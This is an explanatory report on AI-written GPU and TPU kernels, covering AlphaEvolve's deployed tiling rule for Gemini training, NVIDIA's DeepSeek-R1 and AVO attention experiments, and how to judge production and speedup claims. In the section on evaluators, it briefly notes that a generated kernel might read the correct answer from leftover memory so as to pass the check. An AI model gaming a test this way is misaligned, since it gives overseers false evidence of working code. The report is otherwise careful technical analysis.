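# AI-generated kernels in production training and inference, and what they show about AI research acceleration

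## Kernels, speedups and what counts as production use

A kernel is a small program that performs one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on an accelerator, which is a chip built for parallel arithmetic, like a GPU, Google's TPU or Meta's MTIA. A neural network runs as a long sequence of kernels. One multiplies two matrices, the next adds a vector to the result, another rescales it, and so on through every layer. Speeding up a heavily used kernel makes the network cheaper to train or run.

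Since 2025, several companies have reported that AI systems wrote or tuned kernels that went into production, meaning the systems that train the companies' models or serve their users. Google has reported this for the training of Gemini, its family of language models, and Meta for its advertising models. How much we can learn from such a report about the speed of AI research depends on whether the kernel really ran in production, what it replaced, whether it computes the right answer, and how much faster the whole system became.

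People who want to know whether AI has begun to automate AI research watch kernel work partly because a kernel's speedup can be timed, while research ideas have no comparable measure. The work also takes skill: *Towards Automated Kernel Generation in the Era of LLMs* (Yu, Zang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, calls for expert-level understanding of the hardware and describes the engineering as notoriously slow. Faster kernels also help AI development directly, because the same chips can do more training per day. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) reports that at Google, days of automated experiments replaced several months of engineering on one kernel used to train Gemini. But AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's coding system, only handles problems that a program can score. Much of AI research can't be scored this way, so kernels may well be an area where automation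 arrives early.

### Why moving data costs time

An accelerator has a large, slow memory and a small, fast one. *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) reports that the main memory of NVIDIA's A100 GPU holds 40 to 80 gigabytes and delivers 1.5 to 2 terabytes per second. Its on-chip memory, 192 kilobytes on each of 108 processors, delivers around 19 terabytes per second. The on-chip memory is therefore roughly ten times faster and thousands of times smaller. A kernel loads its inputs from the main memory, computes on the chip, and writes the result back.

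Which part takes longest depends on how much arithmetic the kernel does per byte it moves, a ratio called arithmetic intensity. NVIDIA's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide* compares it with the ratio of the chip's arithmetic speed to its memory speed. The online book *Thinking in Bandwidth* puts the chip's ratio at about 295 operations per byte for the H100, a later NVIDIA GPU. A kernel whose arithmetic intensity is above the chip's ratio is compute-bound, and only better use of the arithmetic units will speed it up. A kernel below it is memory-bound, and the arithmetic units spend part of their time waiting for data.

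Adding two lists of numbers falls far below the line. TU Berlin's *GPU Architecture for the Programmer* counts 12 bytes moved per addition, for two numbers read and one written. Multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices falls well above the line, because it takes about 137 billion operations on about 100 megabytes of 16-bit data. That is about 1,400 operations per byte, provided the chip can avoid fetching the same numbers repeatedly.

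Real networks mix the two kinds. *Data Movement Is All You Need* (Ivanov, Dryden and colleagues, 2020) profiled a layer of BERT, an early language model with the same basic design as today's, the transformer. Matrix multiplications made up 99.8% of the arithmetic but only 61% of the running time. Normalizations and simple element-by-element steps made up the other 0.2% of the arithmetic and took 39% of the time. In some respects, the gap between arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth has widened on newer chips. According to the post that introduced *FlashAttention-4*, peak matrix arithmetic speed more than doubled from the H100 to its successor, the B200, while the bandwidth of the on-chip shared memory did not change.

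Fusion is one of kernel writers' two standard remedies. If one kernel adds a vector to a matrix and a second sets the negative entries to zero, the first writes the whole matrix to main memory and the second reads it back. A fused kernel does both steps while the numbers are on the chip. Ivanov and colleagues combined fusion with better data layouts and ran a BERT layer 1.30 times as fast as general-purpose frameworks did.

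The other remedy is tiling, which splits a large matrix multiplication into blocks that fit in the fast memory, so that each block, once loaded, is used in many multiplications. Choosing the block size is difficult because larger blocks reduce memory traffic but still have to fit. According to Novikov and colleagues, the best size also depends on the shapes that the chip's multiplication unit handles best, the memory that neighbouring operations need, and details of the compiler.

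FlashAttention, the best-known family of attention kernels, uses both remedies. Attention is the operation by which a transformer relates every token (a word or piece of a word) to every other. For N tokens it produces an N × N table of scores, turns each row into weights that sum to one, and uses the weights to average a set of vectors. The older implementations wrote the whole table to main memory and read it back. The obstacle to tiling was the middle step, called softmax, because each weight depends on the entire row: it is e^(x − m)/ℓ, where x is the score, m the largest score in the row and ℓ the sum of e^(x − m) over the row. Dao and colleagues used the fact that two blocks with maxima m₁ and m₂ and sums ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ combine exactly:

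m = max(m₁, m₂)

ℓ = e^(m₁ − m) · ℓ₁ + e^(m₂ − m) · ℓ₂

The kernel can therefore work through the row block by block, carrying these two numbers along and rescaling its partial output as it goes, without ever writing the table out. Training needs the table a second time, so the kernel recomputes it. For GPT-2 medium, an early OpenAI language model, this method raised the arithmetic from 66.6 to 75.2 billion operations but cut memory traffic from 40.3 to 4.4 gigabytes and running time from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds.

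### How engineers tuned kernels before language models

Experts have mostly written GPU kernels by hand, and the work is slow. The first FlashAttention kernel came five years after the transformer, and *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo et al., 2025) notes that experts then needed two years after NVIDIA released its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, to port the algorithm to it. FlashAttention-4 illustrates the expertise involved. On the B200, the hardware that computes exponentials had not kept pace with the matrix units, so softmax became the bottleneck. The kernel therefore computes some of the exponentials on other arithmetic units, using a short polynomial approximation.

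Most users get such work through vendor libraries, which are collections of finished kernels such as NVIDIA's cuBLAS for matrix multiplication and cuDNN for neural networks. These libraries make strong baselines (existing implementations against which one measures a new kernel). They also change, so a measured speedup applies to one version of a library. FlashAttention-4 ran 1.1 to 1.3 times as fast as cuDNN version 9.13 on the forward pass. Its developers then helped NVIDIA adopt some of the techniques, and they now say the latest cuDNN performs similarly.

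Compilers handle some cases that libraries miss. PyTorch, the framework many researchers use to write their models, can run a model one operation at a time (eager mode) or pass it through a compiler that fuses operations automatically. The compiler can make only the optimizations covered by its human-written rules.

In autotuning, an engineer writes a kernel with adjustable parts, such as the tile size, and a program times many combinations of settings and keeps the fastest. In 2026, NVIDIA extended the idea to the hidden settings of its own compiler with a tool called CompileIQ. The tool compiles and times a pool of candidate settings, keeps the best, recombines and mutates them, and repeats. One sample configuration uses 32 candidates over 20 generations. In its announcement, NVIDIA credits CompileIQ with gains of "up to 15%" on kernels at Meta, a best-case figure from the vendor.

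Novikov and colleagues, writing from Google, point out that autotuning has to be repeated when the input shape changes, which interrupts researchers while they wait. The alternative is a hand-written rule that picks a good tile size for any shape, but writing one takes deep knowledge of the kernel and the chip. A more basic limit, in the view of Yu and colleagues, is that people still design the space the tuner searches. A tuner can find the best tile size for an existing algorithm, but it won't come up with a new algorithm like FlashAttention.

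### The propose-and-evaluate loop

A language model can write any code, which removes that limit, but much of the code will be wrong. The AI systems in this field therefore share one basic loop. A model proposes a kernel or a change to one. An evaluator, which is an ordinary program, compiles the proposal, checks its output and times it. The result goes into the model's next prompt, and after a set number of rounds the system keeps the fastest kernel that passed the check.

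Designs differ mainly in what they store between rounds. The agent in *FlashInfer-Bench* (Xing, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) generates one kernel, revises it after each evaluation, and picks the best version at the end. AlphaEvolve keeps a database of earlier programs and their scores. In each round it draws one program to improve and several others as inspiration, asks a Gemini model for specific edits, and stores the resulting program with its score. A staged evaluator first runs tests that need little compute, to reject bad candidates early.

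What comes out of the loop can only be as good as the evaluator. Two correct kernels rarely agree to the last digit, because they add numbers in different orders and rounding errors differ, so the evaluator has to allow a tolerance. Xing and colleagues accept an output y when

|y − y_ref| ≤ ε_abs + ε_rel · |y_ref|

holds for every element, where y_ref is the output of a trusted reference and the two ε are small constants. If the tolerance is too tight, good kernels fail. If it's too loose, wrong ones pass. For timing, their evaluator reserves the GPU, runs the kernel a few times to warm up, and averages further runs. It can also start each candidate in a separate process, because a generated program might otherwise read the right answer out of leftover memory instead of computing it.

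KernelBench, which Ouyang and colleagues published in February 2025, turned such an evaluator into a common benchmark. It has 250 tasks: 100 single operations, 100 short sequences of operations that can be fused, and 50 complete network architectures. In each task, a model receives a PyTorch program and must return a faster version with the same behaviour. The evaluator compares the two programs' outputs on five random inputs and then times both. The headline score, fast_p, is the share of tasks on which the new version is correct and has a speedup greater than p. fast_1 is therefore the share of tasks with a correct kernel that is faster than the baseline, and fast_0 is the share with a correct kernel of any speed.

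In early tests, the best models matched or beat eager PyTorch on fewer than 20% of the tasks in a single attempt. When Ouyang and colleagues gave the models execution results and profiler readings over several rounds, fast_1 on the three levels rose from 12%, 36% and 12% to 43%, 72% and 18%. Those figures are now out of date. Yu and colleagues cite a 2026 system, CUDA Agent, that beat eager PyTorch on 99% of the single-operation tasks.

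Any KernelBench score depends on the baseline and the mix of tasks. On the single-operation tasks, the same DeepSeek R1 kernels beat eager PyTorch 12% of the time and compiled PyTorch 38% of the time, because the compiled version has a fixed overhead that is large relative to the runtime of small kernels. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026), a re-examination of the benchmark, found that models did better at fusing memory-bound operations than at compute-bound operations such as matrix multiplication, where the vendor libraries are strongest.

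### From a kernel speedup to an end-to-end gain

A kernel accounts for only part of a system's running time, and the rest of the system does not speed up with it. Call the kernel's runtime share f, the fraction of total running time spent in it. Call the kernel speedup s, the old kernel time divided by the new. If the old total time is 1, then

new time = (1 − f) + f/s

and the whole system runs 1/(new time) times as fast as before. This is Amdahl's law.

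Take an invented training run of 100 hours, 20 of them in a single kernel, so that f = 0.2.

| Change to the kernel | Speedup s | Hours in the kernel | Hours for the run | Time saved overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23% faster | 1.23 | 16.3 | 96.3 | 3.7% |
| 23% less time | 1.30 | 15.4 | 95.4 | 4.6% |
| Twice as fast | 2 | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| No time at all | unlimited | 0 | 80 | 20% |

The first two rows are easy to confuse. A kernel that is 23% faster does 1.23 times as much work per hour, so the old job takes 1/1.23 = 81% of the old time, a saving of 19%. A kernel that takes 23% less time finishes in 77% of the old time and is therefore 30% faster. Announcements often say "a 23% speedup" and leave the reader to guess. (The number is not arbitrary: it is the one attached to Google's deployed kernel change for training Gemini.)

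The last row shows the upper limit. With f = 0.2, no kernel can save more than 20 hours. Even with f = 0.9, the whole system can never run more than ten times as fast, according to the TU Berlin text. In an example from a 2020 NVIDIA slide deck, one layer in a small stack runs six times as fast, but the whole stack runs less than twice as fast.

The overall speedup depends heavily on f, which is a share of time. NVIDIA's CompileIQ announcement puts matrix multiplications at about 70% of the arithmetic in language-model inference and attention at another 25%, and concludes that the two represent more than 90% of the compute. Using 0.9 for f would be a mistake, because these are shares of arithmetic. In BERT, operations that made up 99.8% of the arithmetic took 61% of the time.

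FlashAttention shows that a kernel's speedup can be much larger than the end-to-end speedup it produces. On GPT-2, it computed attention up to 7.6 times as fast as PyTorch's version. Training with it was 15% faster for BERT-large than the record at the time in MLPerf, an industry speed contest, and three times as fast for GPT-2 as with the widely used Hugging Face code. These gains differ partly because attention takes up only part of training time, and partly because a contest record is much harder to beat than general-purpose code. Benchmarks drawn from production systems also find smaller gains end to end for generated kernels. *FastKernels* (2026) reports kernel speedups of 1.6 to 6.6 times, but end-to-end speedups of at most 1.25 times.

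### Four levels of evidence

Claims about AI-generated kernels rest on very different kinds of tests. It helps to sort the claims by how close their evidence comes to a working system, separately from how large the gain is.

1. Timed in isolation. The evaluator runs the kernel alone on prepared inputs, as in KernelBench. This establishes that the kernel is faster on those inputs and on that chip. It leaves f unknown.

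2. Tested inside a real framework. Someone puts the kernel into actual training or serving software and times the whole. Xing and colleagues swapped three versions of a normalization kernel into SGLang, an open-source program for serving language models, and ran Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta. With 64 requests at once, the expert-written version took 0.0112 milliseconds in isolation and two generated ones took 0.0160 and 0.0247. Full requests took 934, 939 and 1,055 milliseconds. They read this as kernel efficiency carrying over directly, but only the ranking did. By Amdahl's law the slowest kernel should have added about three times as much delay as the middle one, and it added 24 times as much. Each figure averages just four requests, so noise may be to blame. Either way, an isolated timing would have been a poor guide to the delay.

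3. Shipped in production. The kernel runs in the system that trains a company's models or serves its users. The evidence is normally a statement by the company, and the statements vary in how much they commit to. NVIDIA writes that leading AI labs already use CompileIQ in production, without naming a lab, a kernel or a gain. A statement that identifies the kernel and the system it runs in is worth a good deal more.

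4. Effect measured after deployment. The company measures the live system once the change is in place and compares the result with what it expected. AlphaEvolve supplies a clean example, though it concerns a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centers and not a kernel. Engineers first tested the rule in a simulator, then on recent workloads it had not seen, and then rolled it out to every data center. Measurements after the rollout agreed with the simulator: the rule recovers on average 0.7% of Google's computing resources that would otherwise sit stranded.

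Outsiders can repeat a test at the first two levels if the code is public, but for the third and fourth they depend almost entirely on what the company discloses.

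## Was the kernel deployed? Attention kernels from NVIDIA and Google

NVIDIA published results on AI-written attention kernels in February 2025 and March 2026, and Google DeepMind published one in May 2025. In each case, engineers timed the code on real GPUs and found it faster than the baseline. Neither company reported that the code from these results went into production, though people often cite all three as production successes. The confusion is understandable because both companies ship a lot of optimized code and describe it in similar language, as Google did on the same page as its attention result.

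### What the wording commits a company to

The AlphaEvolve paper describes the deployment of four engineering results at Google in different terms. Novikov and colleagues write that they "rolled out" the job-scheduling rule and that the tiling rule used in training Gemini "has been deployed in production". They describe a simplified arithmetic circuit as "integrated into an upcoming TPU", which means it is in a chip design but doesn't show that a working chip exists. Google's circuit-synthesis tools had independently found the same simplification. For FlashAttention, the paper mentions only "the potential of incorporating discovered optimizations into existing compilers", which suggests that those optimizations had not yet been deployed.

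Releases in public libraries fall between the second and third levels of evidence. NVIDIA writes that it is "actively releasing" its fastest inference kernels in FlashInfer, a library used by serving programs such as vLLM and SGLang. This makes the kernels available to anyone but doesn't prove that anyone runs them. A release in cuDNN would be stronger evidence. NVIDIA says cuDNN is built into PyTorch, TensorFlow and XLA (Google's compiler), so a kernel that became cuDNN's default would probably reach many production systems without any announcement from their owners. cuDNN already includes some of FlashAttention-4's hand-written techniques.

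| Level | Wording that signals it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Timed in isolation | "experiment", "study", "potential", "up to X% across the evaluated configurations" | Novikov and colleagues on FlashAttention |
| 2. Tested inside a real framework | The name of a serving or training program, with a time for whole requests or training steps | The test of three normalization kernels in SGLang |
| Between 2 and 3 | "releasing" a kernel in a named library or version | NVIDIA on FlashInfer |
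| 3. Shipped in production | "deployed in production", "rolled out" | Novikov and colleagues on the tiling rule |
| 4. Effect measured after deployment | "post-deployment measurements" | Novikov and colleagues on job scheduling |

To show that a kernel was deployed, an announcement's wording has to refer to that particular kernel. The opening paragraph usually covers everything the system has done, so a reader can easily apply the word "deployed" there to a later result that the announcement never says was deployed.

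If a company doesn't say whether it deployed an AI-written kernel, that is some evidence that it didn't, because it would have good reason to advertise the deployment. This is weaker evidence than a denial, but it is stronger when the same document reports deployment for neighbouring results.

### NVIDIA's experiment with DeepSeek-R1

NVIDIA's February 2025 blog post *Automating GPU Kernel Generation with DeepSeek-R1 and Inference Time Scaling* describes a test of whether DeepSeek-R1 would write better attention kernels if given more computing time to answer. DeepSeek-R1 is an openly available model, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, that reasons at length before it answers. NVIDIA's engineers wrote the first prompt by hand, and the model wrote a kernel. A verifier running on an H100 then analysed the kernel and wrote the next prompt. This loop ran for a fixed time, and 15 minutes was enough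 to produce an improved kernel.

The engineers who wrote the sample prompt already knew how a fast attention kernel should work. They asked for a variant of attention that adds the distance between two tokens to their score, and they included the function that computes the distance. They also told the model to multiply by 1.44269504, which is 1/ln 2. A kernel needs this factor if it computes powers of 2 instead of powers of e, a common trick in fast attention code.

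NVIDIA reports that its workflow produced numerically correct kernels for 100% of KernelBench's single-operation tasks (Level 1) and 96% of its short sequences of operations (Level 2). These are fast_0 scores, which measure correctness but not speed. They also depend on the time allowed. On Level 1, the workflow needed more than 10 minutes per problem to get most of the 100 tasks right. The post gives no figure for Level 3, which consists of complete network architectures.

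The speed results are for attention kernels. NVIDIA claims only that the generated kernels were better than those of skilled engineers "in some cases", and there is no number for this in the post's text. The post's chart compares the kernels with FlexAttention, a PyTorch feature for unusual kinds of attention. The user writes a few lines of Python that modify the scores, much like the distance function in NVIDIA's prompt, and a compiler builds the kernel.

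FlexAttention is a respectable baseline but not the fastest one. *Flex Attention* (2024), the paper that introduced it, reported that it ran at 0.68 to 1.43 times the speed of FlashAttention-2, a hand-written kernel, on the variants that both support. On variants that FlashAttention-2 doesn't support, it was 5.5 to 8 times as fast as PyTorch's standard attention function with an explicit mask, which is why people use it. In March 2026, PyTorch's *FlexAttention + FlashAttention-4* reported that running the same user code on top of FlashAttention-4 made it 1.2 to 3.2 times as fast on compute-bound work, on both Hopper, the H100's generation, and its successor, Blackwell. A generated kernel could therefore have beaten the FlexAttention of early 2025 by a good margin and still been slower than an expert's hand-written kernel.

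NVIDIA calls the work an experiment with "early results" and says more work is needed to get good results consistently on a wider range of problems. In its post, NVIDIA mentions no library release and no system running the kernels. The post ends by directing readers to a hosted DeepSeek-R1 service, which offers the language model but not the kernels or the workflow that made them.

ZenML lists the experiment in its database of case studies on LLMOps, the practice of running language models in working systems, so someone who saw only the listing would wrongly think the work had been deployed. The entry, *Automated GPU Kernel Generation Using LLMs and Inference-Time Scaling*, describes the work as an experiment "rather than a fully deployed production system" and advises caution about the claim to have outperformed engineers. It also treats the hosted model as a sign that NVIDIA sees production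 uses for the workflow, but a product link is weak evidence of that. The experiment belongs at level 1.

### AlphaEvolve's edit to compiled FlashAttention code

Google's result came closer to production, because AlphaEvolve edited code from a production system. Google's engineers write FlashAttention in Pallas, an extension of the JAX framework for writing kernels, and wrap it in ordinary JAX code that prepares the inputs and processes the outputs. XLA then translates all of this in stages. Each stage produces a lower-level version of the program, called an intermediate representation, with more detail about the chip that will run it.

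Engineers normally don't edit these representations, because the format exists for debugging and the compiler has already optimized the code heavily. Novikov and colleagues had AlphaEvolve edit them directly to cut the running time of the whole module, meaning the attention kernel plus the code around it. They chose a configuration from an unnamed transformer model that they describe as "highly impactful" and "used for inference at scale on GPUs". The result therefore concerns serving a model on GPUs and is unrelated to the change that sped up Gemini's training.

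Correctness was harder to ensure here than for the tiling rule. AlphaEvolve could not break the kernel by choosing a bad tile size, because tile size doesn't change the mathematical operation, but an edit to the compiled code could make its output wrong. The evaluator therefore ran each proposal and the unmodified code on the same randomized inputs and compared the outputs. Because random tests can miss a fault that only rare inputs trigger, human experts also confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs. This is a much higher standard than KernelBench's five random inputs, and about what a company would want before shipping.

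The attention kernel became 32% faster, and the surrounding code 15% faster. In the announcement, Novikov and colleagues give the kernel speedup as "up to" 32.5%, presumably from the same measurement, although "up to" would normally mean the best of several. Neither text gives the speedup for the whole module, but it has to lie between 15% and 32%, and nearer to 32% if the kernel took up most of the module's runtime. The speedup for the model's users would depend on attention's share of the total runtime, which Google didn't disclose.

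The phrase "used for inference at scale" has probably misled people about whether Google shipped the edited code, but it describes the model from which the configuration came. The announcement adds to the confusion. It opens by saying that Google has deployed algorithms from AlphaEvolve across its data centers, hardware and software, and it presents the FlashAttention result a few paragraphs later. It describes the benefits of the FlashAttention work as future ones, saying that this kind of optimization helps experts find bottlenecks and incorporate the improvements into their code, "enabling future savings in compute and energy".

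The edit was to compiler-generated code, which may explain the caution. When an engineer changes the model or updates the compiler, XLA produces new intermediate code, and an edit made directly to the old version is lost unless someone has changed the compiler to make the same edit. Novikov and colleagues seem to have this in mind when they suggest building the optimizations into compilers for specific uses or, in the longer term, making AlphaEvolve part of the compiler workflow.

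The paper plainly reports that the tiling and scheduling rules were deployed but doesn't do so for the FlashAttention edit, so Google had probably not shipped that edit by May 2025. The evidence for the edit is at level 1. It is strong on correctness and uses a realistic configuration, but it includes no timing of a complete serving system. Google may have adopted the edit since, but the 2025 publications don't show that it did.

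### AVO: a week of unattended search

By 2026 the baselines were much harder to beat. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *AVO*, a paper from NVIDIA, set an AI agent to improve attention on the B200 GPU, where both cuDNN and FlashAttention-4 had taken experts months of work. AVO stands for Agentic Variation Operators. In evolutionary search, the variation operator is whatever turns existing candidates into a new one. In AlphaEvolve and similar systems it has two steps:

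new kernel = Generate(Sample(P))

P is the collection of earlier kernels with their scores. A fixed procedure samples from it, and the language model's only job is to generate code from the sample. AVO replaces both steps with a coding agent:

new kernel = Agent(P, K, f)

K is a library of reference material that includes NVIDIA's programming guides, the Blackwell chip specifications and the FlashAttention-4 source code. For each test configuration, the scoring function f returns the kernel's throughput, or zero if the output is wrong. The agent chooses which earlier kernels to study, what to look up, what to change and when to run a test. If a test fails, the agent diagnoses the problem and tries again before submitting anything. The system saves a new version only if that version passes the correctness check and is at least as fast as the best one so far.

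Agents that run for days tend to get stuck. They fix one compilation error and expose another, or alternate between a fast kernel that is wrong and a correct one that is slow. AVO therefore has a supervisor that watches for stagnation, reviews the history of the search and proposes new directions. Chen and colleagues tested the effect of removing parts of the system in 24-hour runs on two other kernels. The best kernel for one task took 18.4 microseconds with the full system and 34.6 without the supervisor. For the other task, the times were 327 and 484 microseconds. Removing the reference library had a much smaller effect, as the full system's kernels were 2.4% and 12.5% faster than those produced without it.

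In the main run, the agent worked for seven days without human intervention. It tried more than 500 ideas and saved 40 versions of the kernel. The kernel's speed rose in jumps separated by long plateaus. Chen and colleagues examine three of the changes in detail.

FlashAttention rescales its partial output whenever it finds a new maximum. On Blackwell, the fastest kernels divide the computation among groups of threads that run at the same time. One group runs the matrix multiplications, another computes the softmax, and a correction group does this rescaling.

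- Up to version 19, the kernel checked whether any row's maximum had changed, and skipped the rescaling if none had. The check saved some multiplications but made threads wait for one another at every block. Version 20 always multiplies, and uses a factor of 1.0 where nothing has changed. Because all threads now follow the same path, the agent could also swap a memory fence, an instruction that holds threads up until earlier memory operations finish, for a lighter one that only keeps the operations in order. Throughput rose by 8.1% in non-causal attention, where every token attends to every other, and by 1.6% in causal attention, where each token attends only to itself and earlier ones, as in most language models. The gain in causal attention is smaller because blocks with masked entries still use the old check.

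- The kernel processes two blocks of queries at once. The correction group used to wait for both of their matrix multiplications before it started on either. In version 30 it begins on the first result while the second multiplication is still running, which added 1.1% in non-causal attention and 0.4% in causal.

- Each processor on the chip has a fixed budget of registers, its fastest storage. The agent's kernel had divided them as FlashAttention-4 does, with 192 for each of the eight softmax warps (a warp is a bundle of threads that execute together), 80 for each of the four correction warps and 48 for each of the remaining four. Profiling showed that the correction warps were running out and spilling values into slower memory, while the softmax warps had registers to spare. Version 33 changed the split to 184, 88 and 56. Both splits add up to exactly 2,048. The change was worth 2.1% in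 non-causal attention and nothing measurable in causal.

This is real engineering that a tuner working through a fixed list of settings could not have done. The register change made sense only after the agent reorganized the pipeline, because the reorganization put the correction group on the critical path.

But the percentages compare each version with the agent's own previous version, so they are a poor measure of its lead over human experts. In non-causal attention, the three changes together are worth about 12%. The finished kernel only matched both baselines on shorter sequences and beat cuDNN by 1.8% to 2.4% on longer ones, so much of the week's progress was catching up with existing kernels.

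### How large AVO's lead is

Chen and colleagues tuned the kernel on four sequence lengths, from 4,096 to 32,768 tokens, and measured it with the timing script FlashAttention-4's developers had published. They then gave the agent 30 more minutes to adapt the kernel to grouped-query attention, a memory-saving variant in which several sets of queries share one set of keys and values. Finally, they timed both kernels on 80 combinations of batch size, sequence length and masking, only eight of which they had used for tuning.

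| Test | Gain over cuDNN 9.19.1 | Gain over FlashAttention-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard attention, causal, tuned shapes | 0.4% to 3.5% | 5.0% to 10.5% |
| Grouped-query, causal | up to 7.0% | up to 9.3% |
| Grouped-query, non-causal | up to 6.0% | up to 4.5% |
| Standard attention, 80 shapes, average | 9.97% | 3.03% |
| Grouped-query, 80 shapes, average | 7.07% | 2.45% |

The headline figures of 3.5% and 10.5% are the best cases in the top row. The 80-shape test is more informative, and in it the kernel kept its lead on shapes the agent had never tuned for. FlashAttention-4 was the stronger baseline over this wider range, although cuDNN had been stronger on the tuned shapes. The order changed because cuDNN did badly on very long sequences in large batches, where AVO's standard kernel led it by more than 20%.

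Someone choosing a kernel would pick the faster baseline for each shape. AVO's average lead over the faster baseline can't be larger than the smaller of its average leads over the two baselines, so it is at most 3.03% for standard attention and 2.45% for grouped-query attention. That is much less than 10.5%, but still an achievement against code this well tuned.

*Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) describes another agent's attention kernels for Hopper and Blackwell, which beat the corresponding FlashAttention versions on average. But when cuDNN was included in the comparison, their lead over the fastest available kernel was 10% on Hopper and 7% on Blackwell. On Blackwell, cuDNN was the fastest baseline in 92 of 124 tests.

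AVO's gains were larger when experts had done less work on the kernel it was compared with. On GatedDeltaNet, a newer alternative to standard attention, its kernel was up to 4.1 times as fast as the one in an open-source library. On three other kernels, it beat the reference by 10% to 60% after a day's search. In a shorter test on an H100, AVO clearly outperformed three other AI search systems, including an open-source copy of AlphaEvolve, but for one kind of attention used in serving, its kernel was faster than the expert-written reference on only 10.5% of the workloads.

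Chen and colleagues write that the agent explored far more in a week than a human engineer could. They may well be right about the number of ideas tried, but they had no engineer attempt the task for comparison. Comparing the agent's seven days with the months that experts spent would also be unfair to the experts, because the agent had FlashAttention-4's source code from the start. It is unclear how much that helped, because the test without the reference library covered only two other kernels.

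### Whether NVIDIA has released AVO's kernels

All of this is level 1 evidence, though unusually thorough for that level, with strong baselines, repeated timings and many unseen shapes. Chen and colleagues timed the kernels outside a serving program. The main kernels also cover only the forward pass while a model reads its prompt, and training would need a backward pass too.

NVIDIA is the company best placed to deploy the kernel. It owns cuDNN, and the paper thanks the cuDNN and FlashInfer teams for their feedback, but the paper announces no release. In a later post about AVO's results on a reasoning benchmark, NVIDIA repeats the kernel figures, describes them as a study and AVO as a "research project", and again mentions no library or customer. NVIDIA lists only two blog posts by Terry Chen, the paper's first author: this one and one about the DeepSeek-R1 experiment.

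Shipping the kernel in a library would take more work, because a library has to support many head sizes, number formats and masks, and the search covered only one head size and one number format. The lighter memory fence would need particular care. Chen and colleagues explain why it is safe, but memory-ordering mistakes can show up so rarely that an ordinary correctness test may never catch them.

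NVIDIA could still have added the register split or the overlapped pipeline to a newer version of cuDNN without outsiders being able to tell, because cuDNN is closed source. A release note naming either technique would be enough to move AVO up a level.

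## Google's deployed kernel change for training Gemini

The tiling rule that Google uses in training Gemini is the best-documented case of AI-written code changing how a production kernel runs. Novikov and colleagues describe what the rule does, what it replaced, how much faster the kernel became and how much training time Google saved, and they state that Google deployed it. AlphaEvolve rewrote only the function that chooses the kernel's tile sizes, not the kernel itself.

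### How AlphaEvolve searches

To use AlphaEvolve, an engineer supplies a working program and an evaluator. Special comments in the program mark the only parts that AlphaEvolve may edit. The initial code in those parts has to run, but it can be crude. The evaluator takes a candidate program and returns one or more scores, where higher is better. For a kernel, the score can simply be the negative of its running time.

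AlphaEvolve builds its prompts from programs in its database, and the engineer can also add background to them. In the version Google described in 2025, two Gemini models wrote the edits. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the faster model, proposed edits at a high rate, and the more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally contributed better ones. The models usually return an edit as a passage from the current code and its replacement, which leaves the rest of a long file unchanged.

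AlphaEvolve's database keeps a variety of programs, because always building on the highest-scoring one would soon limit the search to small variations on a single idea. It borrows from two older methods in evolutionary computing. In an island model, several populations of programs evolve mostly apart from one another. MAP-Elites groups programs by some trait and keeps the best in each group. The traits can include program length and code complexity, according to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applied the system to computing on encrypted data. A slow program with an unusual design can therefore stay in the database until a later edit makes it fast.

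FunSearch, the 2023 system that AlphaEvolve grew out of, needed millions of samples from a language model, and each evaluation had to finish within 20 minutes on one CPU. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of samples and can spend hours evaluating each candidate on accelerators. Kernel work requires evaluation on accelerators because running a kernel on a TPU is the dependable way to measure its speed there.

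Novikov and colleagues also tested which parts of the design matter. On two mathematical problems, they removed either the evolutionary database or the background in the prompt. On one of these problems, they also replaced the pair of models with a single small model. Each change made the results worse. They report no such test for the kernel task, so it is unclear how much the tiling result depended on a strong language model.

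### Why Google wanted a rule

Gemini's engineers write specialized kernels in Pallas, including one for a matrix multiplication that is important in training. To compute C = AB, a tiled kernel divides A into blocks of M × N numbers, B into blocks of N × P, and C into blocks of M × P. The values of M, N and P must be chosen before the kernel runs.

A simplified calculation shows why the choice is awkward. Suppose A has I rows and K columns, and B has K rows and J columns. A basic tiled kernel reads each block of A once for every column of blocks in C, and each block of B once for every row of blocks in C. In total,

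numbers read = I · J · K · (1/M + 1/P)

so larger blocks mean less traffic to main memory. But the fast memory has to hold a block of each matrix at the same time:

numbers held = M·N + N·P + M·P

For two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices with N = 128, raising M and P from 128 to 512 cuts the numbers read from 1.07 billion to 268 million. It also raises the numbers held on the chip from about 49,000 to 393,000, which may not fit in the space other operations leave.

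The shape of the matrices further complicates the choice of tile size. If A has 4,100 rows instead of 4,096, blocks of 512 rows don't fit evenly. The kernel needs a ninth row of blocks for the last four rows, and if it fills the empty space with zeros, it does 12% more arithmetic than necessary. With blocks of 128 rows, the waste is only 3%. So the best tile size for one shape can be a poor one for a nearly identical shape, and the compiler's quirks add to the difficulty.

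Autotuning would need a new search for each shape, whereas a rule returns M, N and P immediately, even for shapes that nobody has timed. Google's experts had already written such a rule by hand, and AlphaEvolve was used to search for a better one. AlphaEvolve's search needs language models, but Google then runs only ordinary code in training.

### How the evaluator timed and tested the rules

Novikov and colleagues automatically collected realistic input shapes from the kernel's users. They gave half the shapes to AlphaEvolve for the search and kept the other half for testing. For each candidate rule, the evaluator ran the kernel on real TPUs with the tile sizes the rule picked, and AlphaEvolve tried to minimize the running time.

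Timing the finished rule on the second half of the shapes, which the search didn't use, shows whether it merely lists a good tile size for each shape in the search and handles other shapes badly. It is a weaker test of how the rule will do on a future Gemini model or a new TPU, because both halves came from the same users. Novikov and colleagues also don't specify whether their main reported speedup comes from the unseen half alone. If it includes shapes from the search, it probably slightly overstates the speedup on unseen shapes.

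Correctness needed much less checking, because the kernel multiplies the same two matrices whatever tile size the rule picks. A bad choice can make the kernel slow or the blocks too large for the chip to hold, but it doesn't change the product beyond the usual rounding differences. Novikov and colleagues therefore describe the kernel as correct "by construction."

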